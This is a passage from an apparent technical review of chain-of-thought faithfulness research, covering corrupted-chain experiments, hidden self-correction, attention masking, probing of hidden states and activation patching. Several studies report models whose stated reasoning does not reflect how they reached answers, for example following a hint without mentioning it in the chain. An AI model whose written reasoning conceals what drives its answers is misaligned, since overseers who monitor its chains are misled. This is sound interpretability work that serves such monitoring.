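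The harmless edits to the middle of the chain also do not show that the values there were unused, because the model received a finished chain and had only the answer left to write. Every step that might have used a middle value was already written, with its correct result. To test whether a later step depends on an earlier one, the experimenter has to let the model write the later step itself.

The 92% also shows that the model used the earlier steps, probably combined with the question. Its question-only accuracy on these problems was 6%, yet it usually reached the right answer with the last third of the reasoning corrupted and no answer sentence to copy. In this it resembles the imaginary model above, which can't solve the problem in one pass but can finish it once part of the work is done.

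Removing a sentence can have side effects. When Garcia replaced the answer sentence with "The calculation above gives the result", Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on intact chains fell from 61% to 27%. An earlier placeholder, which mentioned verifying the computation, led the same model to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. To compare the formats fairly, Garcia used the 76 problems that the model got right in both. On these, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer sentence and 11 points without it. This agrees with the result for the smaller model, but the problems were selected after the experiment.

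### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer

A more direct test is to keep every reasoning step correct and change only the stated answer. A model that relies on the steps should still answer correctly, while one that copies the stated answer should get it wrong. The table shows Garcia's results on GSM8K.

| Model | Question only | Correct chain | Wrong final line: answers correctly | Wrong final line: copies it |
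|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.5% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Copying the wrong answer is nearly universal at 7 billion parameters and almost absent at 32 billion. Part of that difference comes from the materials, because the first three models were given a more emphatic wrong ending than Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B were. With the milder ending, Qwen 2.5 copied the wrong answer in 59% of cases at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. Copying therefore declines with size within this family, but from a lower rate than the first comparison suggests. The Qwen3-14B result shows that size alone doesn't determine the rate. No model in the study was larger than 32B.

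The untuned base version of Qwen 2.5-7B copied the wrong answer in 90% of cases, even more often than the tuned version, so instruction tuning is not the main cause of the copying. Qwen 2.5-3B copied wrong answers added to its own chains about as often as those added to prepared ones, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the chain.

The 32B model answered 94% of problems correctly when the chain's final line gave a wrong answer, compared with 30% when it saw only the question. It must therefore have used the chain's steps on most problems. But the last calculation in a GSM8K chain usually contains the correct answer too, so the model could have copied it from there without redoing the arithmetic.

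Garcia also tested all four combinations of correct or corrupted reasoning followed by a correct or wrong answer line. He concludes that the reasoning matters far less than the answer line. That holds when the line is correct, where corrupting the reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy only from 100% to 95%. When the line was wrong, however, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy from 40% to 2%. The reasoning therefore had considerable influence, but this showed only when the answer line was wrong.

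The effect of a stated answer depends on its position as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 2% of cases when it was in a header before the question and in 59% when it was at the end of the chain. This is a reason for caution when comparing edits at different points in a chain, since position can change the size of an edit's effect.

### Right answers after uncorrected errors

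Reasoning models write a thinking section and then a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this division to look for corrections that don't appear in the thinking section. They had GPT-5 begin a solution, make an arithmetic error at the first opportunity and stop there. Four models continued the thinking and then gave their answers. Phan and colleagues scored the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

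One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted opening contains the error "3+4=6". The 32-billion-parameter version of R1 continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16 and ended its thinking with $20. It then gave the correct final answer of $18.

Phan and colleagues call this pattern of wrong thinking followed by a right answer "hidden self-correction" and attribute it to an internal mechanism that detects the error. On GSM8K, it occurred in 55% to 78% of cases for the three R1 models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. These models corrected the error within their thinking in less than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error within its thinking in 43% of cases and showed hidden self-correction in 20%.

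The correction is missing only from the thinking section. In the printed example, the final answer is a short worked solution in which the model writes "3+4=7" and "16-7=9". The final section therefore works as a second chain, and because the model can still see the question, an alternative explanation is that it solves the problem again. Question-only accuracy in a single pass can't rule this out, because the model has many tokens to work with in the final section.

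Phan and colleagues ran two controls to address this objection. In one, they hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, leaving the corrupted thinking as the only context. In the other, they kept the question but made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". A further variant ended the thinking immediately after the inserted error. The table gives the share of GSM8K cases in which the thinking was wrong but the final answer was right.

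| Model | Original design | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | Thinking closed after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1, 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1, 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1, 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

The pattern persists in every variant. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models aren't bypassing the thinking, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

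Hiding the question doesn't necessarily hide the numbers in it. In the printed example, the thinking restates every number needed, including the "3+4" that it adds up wrongly. A model that sees only this text can redo the sum, and the model does so in its answer. The control therefore shows that recomputation from the chain is possible in most cases, but not that the model recomputes from the chain when it can also see the question. The rates also fell by 7 to 15 points for the R1 models. The thinking may have omitted something that the model needed from the question in those cases, or the missing question may just have made the input unusual.

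The required opening phrase may encourage the model to use its thinking, but it removes nothing, so the question remains in the input. In the example, the model writes "Based on my thinking above" and immediately follows it with "3+4=7", which contradicts the thinking.

The results in the last column are the most consistent with the models solving the problem afresh. The models had almost no thinking to rely on, yet they answered correctly 67% to 81% of the time, at least as often as after a full section of corrupted thinking. Phan and colleagues interpret this as stronger self-correction, since the error has not yet spread. But a model that ignored the thinking and worked from the question would also do well. A run with an empty thinking section would have shown how often the models answer correctly using the final section alone.

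Models may also have memorised the answers to public benchmarks. To test for that, Phan and colleagues repeated the original design on newly made GSM8K-style problems, and the pattern persisted.

They also point out that the effect almost disappears in ordinary runs, where wrong thinking was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of GSM8K cases. Wrong thinking was itself rare, so a fairer figure is the share of wrong thinking that ended in a right answer, which was 5% to 11%. That is still far below the rates after an inserted error. But ordinary mistakes cluster on problems the model finds hard, where a second attempt would probably fail too, while inserted errors mostly fall on problems it can solve. The same difference would therefore appear whether the model detects errors or solves the problem twice.

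The stronger evidence for detection comes from changing the model's hidden states. Phan and colleagues averaged the states during final answers that followed corrupted thinking, subtracted the average for answers that followed clean thinking, and added the difference to the model's states as it ran. On GSM8K with inserted errors, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the same vector lowered it to just over 50%. Something along that direction affects how often the model overrides a corrupted chain, but this result doesn't show which operands the model uses when it does.

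### Hiding the question while the model answers

After the model has written its chain, an experimenter can either delete the question and have the model reprocess the chain without it, or block attention from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens and leave everything else unchanged. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *CASE*. They set the attention score between each answer position and each question position to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero in every head and layer.

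Blocking attention to the question leaves in place any question information already held in the chain's hidden states. The model computed those states while the question was visible, so they may hold a value carried from the question, which deleting the question would remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and count such information as part of the chain. That suits their aim of improving the model's dependence on its reasoning, but it makes the mask unsuitable for separating a written value from a carried one.

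They varied how much of the question they masked on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already trained to rely on its chain of thought. The last three columns show how often its answer changed after each intervention.

| Question tokens masked | Accuracy | Dots in place of the chain | Chain for a different answer | Different question, same chain |
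|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 32.6% | 99.2% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 24.4% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 95.0% | 74.6% | 65.0% |

Accuracy was the same whether the question was fully masked or fully visible. The chain and its hidden states were therefore enough to produce the answers the model would have given with the question visible.

Replacing the chain with dots changed a third of the answers when none of the question was masked, so the model could often reach the same answer from the question alone. It changed 95% when the whole question was masked. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as stronger reliance on the chain. But a model that can see neither the question nor a chain can only guess, and guessing on a true-or-false task would match the earlier answer about half the time. The 95% rate therefore suggests that the model often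 failed to give a usable answer.

The most surprising result is in the last column. When Wang and colleagues swapped the question for another and kept the chain, the fully masked model changed its answer in 65% of cases, nearly three times as often as the unmasked one. They attribute this to the model lacking information about which proposition to judge. But the answer tokens could not attend to either question, and the text of the chain was the same. The measure seems to require the model to process the chain again under the new question. If it did, then apart from some randomness in sampling, the difference must have come through the chain's hidden states, which would make it a case of the leak described above.

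Wang and colleagues also compared masking with deletion on ARC-Easy. The mask hid the question's content but left the answer options visible, whereas after deletion the model answered from the chain alone. Accuracy was 94.4% with masking and 93.8% with deletion. Swapping the question changed 0.2% of answers under masking and 20.2% under deletion. The 20.2% figure is hard to explain, because a deleted question can't influence the answer. Until someone explains it, the comparison is weak evidence for preferring either method.

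### What suffices and what the model uses

Even a perfect version of this control wouldn't show where the model gets an intermediate result in ordinary runs. If the model still writes "A=1+5" after someone removes "B=2+3" from its input, the chain was sufficient for the 5. But the model may not have taken the 5 from the chain when the question was still there.

Suppose that in ordinary runs a model takes B from the written value in 20% of cases, from the chain's operands in 10%, and from the question in 70%. If the question is removed and the model uses the written value in all of that 70% instead, it will copy an edited "B=8" in 90% of cases. This correctly measures what the model does without the question, but it overestimates ordinary read-back, since 90% is more than four times the ordinary rate of 20%.

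Question-only accuracy likewise shows whether the model can get a result from the question alone, but not whether it does so when the chain is also available. In the running example, the model can get the 5 from either the question or the chain, so both controls come out positive regardless of which one it uses.

Failures can be more informative than successes. If the model can't produce a value when either the chain or the question is removed, the removed part contributed something in ordinary runs. This assumes the model failed because information was missing, not because an input without a question was unlike anything in its training. One clear use of removing the question is to rule out re-derivation in the value edit. An 8 then indicates read-back and a 5 indicates recomputation, but only for the altered condition and only if no carried value remains.

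Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn both controls into continuous measures. They compare the model's full probability distribution over answers with the distribution it gives when a mask blocks one of the sources. With $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the chain and $A$ for the answer, the measures are

$$\text{KL-DE}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid Q,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big),\qquad \text{KL-Nec}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid Q,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid Q)\big).$$

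$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. KL-DE measures how much the answer shifts when the model generates it without access to the question. Jia and colleagues treat this shift as a sign of a direct route from question to answer. KL-Nec measures how much the answer shifts without access to the chain. Both would be close to zero for the 5 in "A=1+5", since either source gives 5 with near certainty, so the measures taken literally would imply that neither source is necessary.

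A second pair of measures leaves all the text in place. If $g_t$ is the size of the gradient at token $t$, which indicates how strongly a tiny change to that token's input vector would affect the answer's probability, then

$$\text{Grad-DE}=\frac{\sum_{t\in Q} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t},\qquad \text{Grad-Nec}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

The shares of total sensitivity that fall on the question and on the chain come closer to measuring use, because the model has access to everything during the measurement. But a sum over tokens favours the longer text, so a wordy chain gets a larger share just for being long. Sensitivity to the chain also does not distinguish read-back from recomputation.

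To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hard science questions with a misleading hint, using only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged whether the chain mentioned the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and those of the 14-billion-parameter R1 model in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more reliant on its chain, which agrees with the judges' results. KL-Nec showed a clear difference between the models but ranked them in the wrong order. This may be because KL-Nec also depends on how well a model can answer without a chain, which varies between models regardless of how they use one. A comparison of only two models gives limited support to the gradient measures, but it is enough to show that KL-Nec can be misleading.

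### Training without the direct path

Developers can try to train a model to work from its chain if it does not do so reliably. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of example. The first kind was ordinary. The second paired the question with a chain that argued for a different answer, and the model had to give that answer. The third added a false cue to the question, such as an MIT professor's belief in a wrong option, and the model had to ignore the cue. The fourth left out the question's content, so the model had to answer from the chain. The researchers then applied the attention mask when running the trained models.

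Training alone did little to make the answers depend on the chain. On ARC-Easy, replacing the chain with dots changed 4.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before training and 7.8% after it. With masking, the figure was 61.0% without training and 63.6% with it. Training had a clearer effect on the question's influence. When Wang and colleagues swapped the question but kept the chain, 35.8% of answers changed before training and 23.0% after. The model had learned to follow a chain that conflicted with the question, but evidently it still answered from the question when it had no usable chain.

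Jia and colleagues instead changed reinforcement learning, in which a model writes chains and answers, receives a reward for correct ones, and updates its weights to make those more likely. Their four methods alter only the update, leaving the writing and the rewards unchanged. The first blocks attention from the answer to the question while computing the update. The second leaves the computation unchanged but prevents the update from strengthening those attention links. The third lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights. The fourth disturbs the question's hidden states, which makes relying on them less rewarding.

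They tried all four on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under standard training, Gemma3-1B learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it in its chain. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often. A mention doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, so Jia and colleagues also changed the hint's value in one place at a time, either in the question or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the distribution over answers. They combined the two shifts into one score:

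$$\frac{|KL_{\text{chain}}|-|KL_{\text{question}}|}{|KL_{\text{chain}}|+|KL_{\text{question}}|}$$

If the edit in the chain produces a shift of 3 and the edit in the question produces a shift of 1, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the copy in the question has more influence.

This test edits the same number in each of the two places it appears, and it is the most direct comparison of the two sources among these experiments. Under standard training the score became increasingly negative, so the model was taking the hint from the question even when its chain repeated it. The score stayed near or above zero with the first three methods and was less consistent with the fourth. Each edit makes the two copies disagree, so the score still describes how the model handles a conflict, but it doesn't depend on removing either source.

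Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems without hints, using the method that restricts learning to the chain's tokens, and then added wrong hints at test time. The model followed these hints about as often as a model with standard training did, so the method's benefit did not extend to ignoring bad hints in general. When it followed a hint, its chain usually contained the hint, whereas hints appeared less and less often in the other model's chain as training went on.

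## Reading intermediate values from hidden states

Hidden states might show whether a model carried a value or re-derived it from the prompt, which editing the text can't show. If the model works out that B is 5 while it processes the question, its hidden states contain a 5 before the chain begins, and a probe trained on them may detect it.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio proposed the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study the role of each layer in a network. To build one for B, an experimenter runs the language model on thousands of problems, saves the hidden state at one position after one layer, and labels it with the correct value of B. The language model itself doesn't change. For a hidden state $h$, the probe computes a score for each digit $s$ and predicts the digit with the highest score:

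$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{s}\,(w_s\cdot h+b_s)$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_s$ and the numbers $b_s$ so that the correct digit tends to score highest. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new problems. The probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, plus a constant.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy indicates that the hidden state contains the information, and low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Accuracy can depend heavily on the type of probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared several types at the equals signs in arithmetic chains. A logistic probe, which has the form given above, predicted the model's output with about 92% accuracy in the top layers, while the type the paper calls linear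 did poorly.

### When does a value become readable?

The most relevant probing study is by Kudo and colleagues, who published it in the Findings of EACL 2026. They trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2+3 goes with 5. They dated each value $v$ by the first position $t$ at which the probe for the best layer $l$ was more than 90% accurate:

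$$t^*(v)=\min\{t \mid \max_l \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v)>0.9\}$$

Positions count from 0 at the start of the chain, so a negative $t^*$ means the value was readable while the model was still processing the question. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B at all five levels. Each question in the table is one example, and the actual problems varied the letters, the digits and the choice between plus and minus.

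| Level and question | Value | Best accuracy before the chain | Best accuracy within the chain | First above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A=1+B, B=2; A=? | B | 100% | 100% | in the question |
| | A | 35.8% | 100% | at "A=3" |
| 2: A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | A | 49.2% | 100% | at "A=5" |
| | B | 21.6% | 94.7% | at "B=6" |
| 3: A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | B | 50.5% | 100% | at "B=5" |
| | A | 17.9% | 97.4% | at "A=6" |
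| 4: A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | B | 47.7% | 100% | at "B=5" |
| | A | 17.2% | 100% | at "A=6" |
| | C | 43.7% | 23.7% | never |
| 5: A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | C | 50.6% | 100% | at "C=3" |
| | B | 22.6% | 100% | at "B=5" |
| | A | 18.1% | 100% | at "A=6" |

The running example is a level 3 problem. Before the chain, the probe got B right in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. Within the chain, it reached 100% for B and either 97.4% or 100% for A, because two of the paper's tables give different figures. The only value that passed the threshold before the chain was B at level 1, which is given in the question. C at level 4, a distractor not needed for the answer, never became readable.

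The other eight models showed the same pattern at level 3. Their accuracy on B before the chain ranged from 28.9% for Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, and both values passed 90% once the chain was under way. Kudo and colleagues concluded from these results and from patching experiments that language models compute intermediate values and answers while they write the chain, not while they read the question.

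At level 3, the 17.9% for A is probably just guessing. Five of the nine models have exactly 17.8% here, as expected if 17.8% of the test problems shared an answer and the probe always chose it. The 50.5% for B is also low, but it is too high for guessing, so the hidden states evidently contain something related to B before the chain begins. The researchers had to choose the threshold that determines whether this counts as having computed B.

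A 90% threshold can also miss a computation that did take place. When Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer without a chain, it got 77.8% of the problems right, so it must have computed most of the answers somehow, but no probe passed 90% at any position. The probe's labels are the correct answers, and the model wrote something else in the other 22% of cases, so even a probe that perfectly detected what the model was about to write would score only about 78%.

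### Why accuracy within the chain is high

B first passed the threshold in "B=5", just before the model wrote the 5. At that point the hidden states must contain whatever the model needs to write a 5, so a good probe would find the value there even if the model had computed it much earlier. The perfect score shows that the value was available by then, but it doesn't show when the model computed it.

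*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) demonstrates the problem using chains that mention several candidate answers before the conclusion. A probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before that answer first appeared in the conclusion, but was 85.7% accurate one token before. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe at the positions just before earlier mentions of a candidate, once to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and once to predict its eventual answer. In two model families, the probe predicted the upcoming mention far more accurately, but the eventual answer was easier to predict in another setting with a different model and task.

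Once the model has written "B=5", later tokens can attend to the 5, which gives a probe for B another easy source of information. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that hidden states from the end of a chain may contain information copied from the chain's own text. Probe accuracy after the written 5 therefore doesn't show whether the model also carried its own 5. The positions before the chain are the most useful for detecting a carried value, but the argument there depends on a probe that mostly failed.

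### A digit that ordinary probes miss

Merin's preprint, dated 13 November 2026, argues that such a failure is weak evidence. Merin gave word problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Ouro, a looped model that runs its layers up to four times. Merin then trained ordinary probes at the last token of the prompt to identify the last digit of one number in the question. This is a simpler target than a computed value because the digit is copied from the question.

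An ordinary probe, which reads one hidden state at a time, was right in only 12% to 27% of cases when tested on kinds of question it was not trained on. Random guessing would be right in 10%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the digit has almost no effect on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

To test that, Merin used *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in a single token. For example, a question that mentions 43 benches can be turned into ten versions with 40 to 49 benches. Everything else is the same in all ten, so any difference between their hidden states must come from that digit. As a simplification, suppose the hidden state for question $f$ with digit $d$ is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the digit:

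$$h_{f,d}\approx m_f+u_d$$

The average over the ten versions is then $m_f+\bar u$, and subtracting it leaves $u_d-\bar u$, which does not depend on the question. A probe trained on these differences and tested on types of question it had not seen identified the digit in 92% to 97% of cases in the smaller Ouro model, and in 79% to 88% on average in the other three. The digit must therefore be present in much the same form from one question to the next.

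The ordinary probe does badly because $u_d$ is small compared with the differences between questions. In the smaller Ouro model, changing the digit produced only 5% to 7% as much variation as changing the question. More training data helped, but even with about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52% accuracy, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In that model's other layers, accuracy was at most 29%.

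The minimal-pair probe has to compare versions of the same question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't identify the digit from a single new prompt. The comparison still shows that an ordinary probe can miss information that the hidden states contain.

It is less clear how much this weakens the study by Kudo and colleagues. Their problems share one format at each level, so there is much less variation that could make a digit hard to detect. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, Merin's ordinary probe identified copied operands in 96% to 100% of cases. In a replication of the level 3 task, a probe like the one Kudo and colleagues used identified B's first operand in only 59% of cases at the last prompt token, where minimal pairs gave 100%. But at the end of "B=2+3", the probe identified both operands in every case. Kudo and colleagues took the best accuracy over all positions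 in the question, so their method would have detected both. The objection is strongest for studies that use varied word problems and probe only the end of the prompt.

It is also unknown whether a computed value would be as hard to find as a copied one. In small transformers that Merin trained on problems without varied wording, an ordinary probe found a computed value about as well as minimal pairs did. Merin did not make this comparison in a pretrained language model.

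### When a probe does the addition

A successful probe before the chain can mislead in the opposite direction, because the probe may compute the intermediate value itself. Even a linear probe can add two numbers, although Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may infer features it does not use.

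Suppose that the hidden state contains copies of B's operands, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and that the model has not added them. A probe can give each possible sum $s$ the score

$$2s(d_1+d_2)-s^2=(d_1+d_2)^2-(d_1+d_2-s)^2.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $s=d_1+d_2$, so the probe always predicts the correct sum. The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the operands plus a constant, which a linear probe can compute. For the digits 2 and 3, the scores for 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24. Excluding test equations from the training set doesn't stop the probe from predicting the correct sum, because the formula works for any pair of digits.

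Real level 3 problems are harder for such a probe because B may be a difference. Subtraction requires the opposite sign on $d_2$, so one set of weights can't handle both operations. A probe that always added would get about half the problems right if the two operations were equally common. That is close to the 50.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but this may be a coincidence, especially as the figure varied widely between models.

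Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, their probe had often predicted the right one at an earlier token. In one case the model wrote 0 where B was 4. The model may have computed the 4 and then lost it, but here too it may have held only the operands, with the probe doing the arithmetic.

The same danger applies to anything that leaves a trace in the hidden states. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park to the word problems and, using minimal pairs, recovered the number and colour of the park's benches almost perfectly at the last prompt token in the smaller Ouro model. If even irrelevant details are present there, the operands of a calculation probably are too.

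### The copy ceiling

Merin's first control measures how well a probe could do given only copies of the operands. It uses families of problems in which only the two operands vary. The target is the remainder when their sum is divided by 5. Merin trained one probe to predict this remainder from the model's hidden states. A second probe of the same type received only the operands' digits, each encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the digit. The second probe's accuracy is the *copy ceiling*.

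If the hidden state contains only separate contributions from the two operands, $a$ and $b$, it has the form $f(a)+g(b)$, and no linear probe on it should exceed this ceiling. The second probe has a separate input for every possible digit, so it can compute any function of $a$ plus any function of $b$, which includes anything a linear probe on $f(a)+g(b)$ could compute.

The remainder is a useful target because separate copies reveal little about it. If all pairs of digits from 0 to 9 are equally common, knowing only $a$ or only $b$ leaves all five remainders equally likely. The second probe then has nothing to learn from training and stays at the 20% expected from guessing. For the plain sum, the formula above would let it reach 100%, so a probe on the hidden states could not do better.

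Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the operands, but not that it has added them. Merin had the smaller Ouro model process additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?" and probed the last prompt token for combinations of the final digits. Accuracy was 0.37 above the ceiling for the sum and 0.46 above it for the difference. The question did not ask for a difference, so the model presumably mixes the operands in a way that makes many combinations readable.

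### The operation swap

The second control tests whether the readable combination changes with the operation the problem requires. Merin wrote pairs of word problems that differ in only one phrase, such as "gave her B more stickers" and "took B of her stickers". The first version requires $a+b$ and the second requires $a-b$. Both versions then subtract a third number, $c$, so the model never has to write the intermediate result.

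For each version, the analysis removes everything that separate copies of the numbers can explain, and the answer too where it could confuse the result. It then groups the remaining hidden states by their value of $a+b$ and calculates what share of the variation the group averages explain, before doing the same for $a-b$. Let $D_+$ be the share for $a+b$ minus the share for $a-b$ on plus problems, and let $D_-$ be the reverse on minus problems. The statistic is their average:

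$$I=\frac{D_++D_-}{2}$$

Averaging $D_+$ and $D_-$ cancels any fixed bias. If differences always explain an extra 0.01, $D_+$ falls by 0.01 and $D_-$ rises by 0.01, so $I$ stays the same.

The results for the smaller Ouro model, at the last position before it writes the answer's final digit, show how this works.

| | Share explained by $a+b$ | Share explained by $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
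| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Here $D_+$ is 0.002 and $D_-$ is 0.007, so $I$ is 0.0045. To judge the size of $I$, Merin divides it by $N$, the average share explained by the combination that each problem needs. $N$ is 0.007, so the ratio is about 0.64 with these rounded figures. The preprint reports 0.63.

Merin set the threshold for this ratio using 420 sets of synthetic hidden states, which contained copies of the operands and a generic nonlinear mixture of them, but no term for the sum or difference. The largest ratio these sets produced by chance was 0.19. Multiplying this by 1.5 and rounding up gave a threshold of 0.30, and none of another 420 synthetic sets passed it. A positive result also requires $D_+$ and $D_-$ to be above zero and $I$ to be statistically distinguishable from zero. If the upper end of the interval for $I$ is below a tenth of $N$, the combination does not follow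 the operation. Results in between count as unclear.

Ouro's result is positive, but it accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The model may have computed $a+b$ on the way to the answer, $a+b-c$, or it may have found the answer first and then added $c$ back. Both explanations predict the same digits, so no probe can distinguish them.

An earlier version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variation, and it failed its positive control. Merin tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, one token before the model wrote B, where the hidden state must contain what is needed to write the value. The result, +0.017, was too low to pass because the hidden state identified the pair of operands so clearly that a probe could learn almost any function of them. Even four randomly chosen functions of the pair were readable with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the required combination could not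 stand out.

The version based on variation passed two new controls, one with Qwen2.5-7B and one with Mistral-7B. Merin designed it after seeing why the first version failed, but fixed the formula and threshold before running the new controls. The Mistral test replaced one with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had solved too few problems to qualify. The evidence that the swap detects real values in pretrained models therefore comes from two steps of one arithmetic task. The evidence was also unclear three tokens before the model wrote B, so the swap seems to work best when the value is about to appear.

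### Testing the early sub-answer again

Merin then applied both controls to the level 3 task in Qwen2.5-7B, using the same format as Kudo and colleagues. Before the chain, the ordinary probe reached 64% accuracy for B and 32% for A, somewhat better than in the original study. Accuracy exceeded the copy ceiling by 0.38 at the end of "B=2+3" in the question and by 0.14 at the last prompt token, so the model had begun to combine the operands before it wrote anything.

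The operation swap gave unclear results at both positions. The values of $I$ were slightly positive, at 0.020 and 0.010, but the hidden states favoured the difference on plus problems as well as minus problems. Generic mixing could produce this pattern, but so could a value the model had computed, since the positive controls showed the same pattern a few tokens before the model wrote the value. The re-test neither confirms nor rules out that the model computes B early.

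This weakens the probing evidence for the original conclusion but does not contradict that conclusion. Kudo and colleagues considered 50.5% too low to indicate a computed value, but a less cautious researcher could have taken it as early computation in half the problems. Neither interpretation is safe, because the operands alone might account for the figure. Merin's own interventions on hidden states are broadly consistent with the conclusion that models compute B while writing the chain. The re-test covers only one of the nine models and one of the five levels.

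Merin also examined a suggestion by Kudo and colleagues that when a model answers incorrectly without a chain, its hidden states probably don't contain the intermediate value. In the replication, the probe found B slightly more often when the answer was wrong (77% of cases) than when it was right (73%). But two thirds of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where B was easiest to read. Among problems with the same operations, the probe did about 4 points worse on wrong answers, a difference small enough to be chance.

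### Readable values and the routes

Even a perfect probe would not show which route the model took. Just before the model writes the 5 in "A=1+5", the probe would detect a 5 with 100% accuracy whichever route the model had taken.

The perfect probe would be more useful before the chain, because finding no 5 there would rule out the model having carried one from the question. Prompt re-derivation would remain possible, because the 2 and the 3 are still in the question. The model could add them while writing "B=5" and add them again a few tokens later. So even if the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues is correct, it doesn't show that "A=1+5" depends on "B=5".

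Finding a 5 before the chain would show that a carried value was available, but not that the model used it. Networks store information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on synthetic data with a random property unrelated to the task, and a probe could still recover it well above chance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a more direct example from small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from their hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the depth information did not worsen their predictions on the harder test sets.

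Combining a probe with an edited chain would not solve the problem either. After the value edit "B=2+3, B=8", a probe might find both 5 and 8 in the hidden state just before the next digit. That would suggest two sources were contributing, provided the probe had not added the 2 and the 3 itself. If the model then wrote 8, the 5 might still have influenced the score for 8 without changing the output. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the 5 in the hidden state and see whether the output changed.

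## Patching the equations of a written chain

Activation patching changes a model's hidden states without changing the text. An experimenter runs the model on one problem, saves its hidden states, and copies some of them into a run on another problem. If the second run then produces the first problem's value, the copied states influenced the output.

### How a patch works

The recipient, the run that receives the states, is the running example, in which B is 5. The donor is a problem of the same form with different numbers, such as "A=2+B, B=3+4; A=?". In its chain, "A=2+B, B=3+4, B=7, A=2+B, A=2+7, A=9", B is 7.

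Kudo and colleagues used pairs like this to follow up their probing results. To test the 5 in "A=1+5", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the donor problem and save its hidden states.
2. Give the model the recipient's text up to "A=1+".
3. As the model processes that text, replace the hidden states of one equation, in a band of four layers, with the donor's states for the same equation.
4. Let the model write one token, always the one with the highest score.

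The second step, forced decoding, keeps the recipient's text fixed even where the patch would have made the model write something else. All problems at one level share a format, so the donor's tokens line up with the recipient's. The 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B form seven bands, and eight equations precede the target, counting "A=?" and the unfinished "A=1+". Patching each equation in each band separately gives 56 patches.

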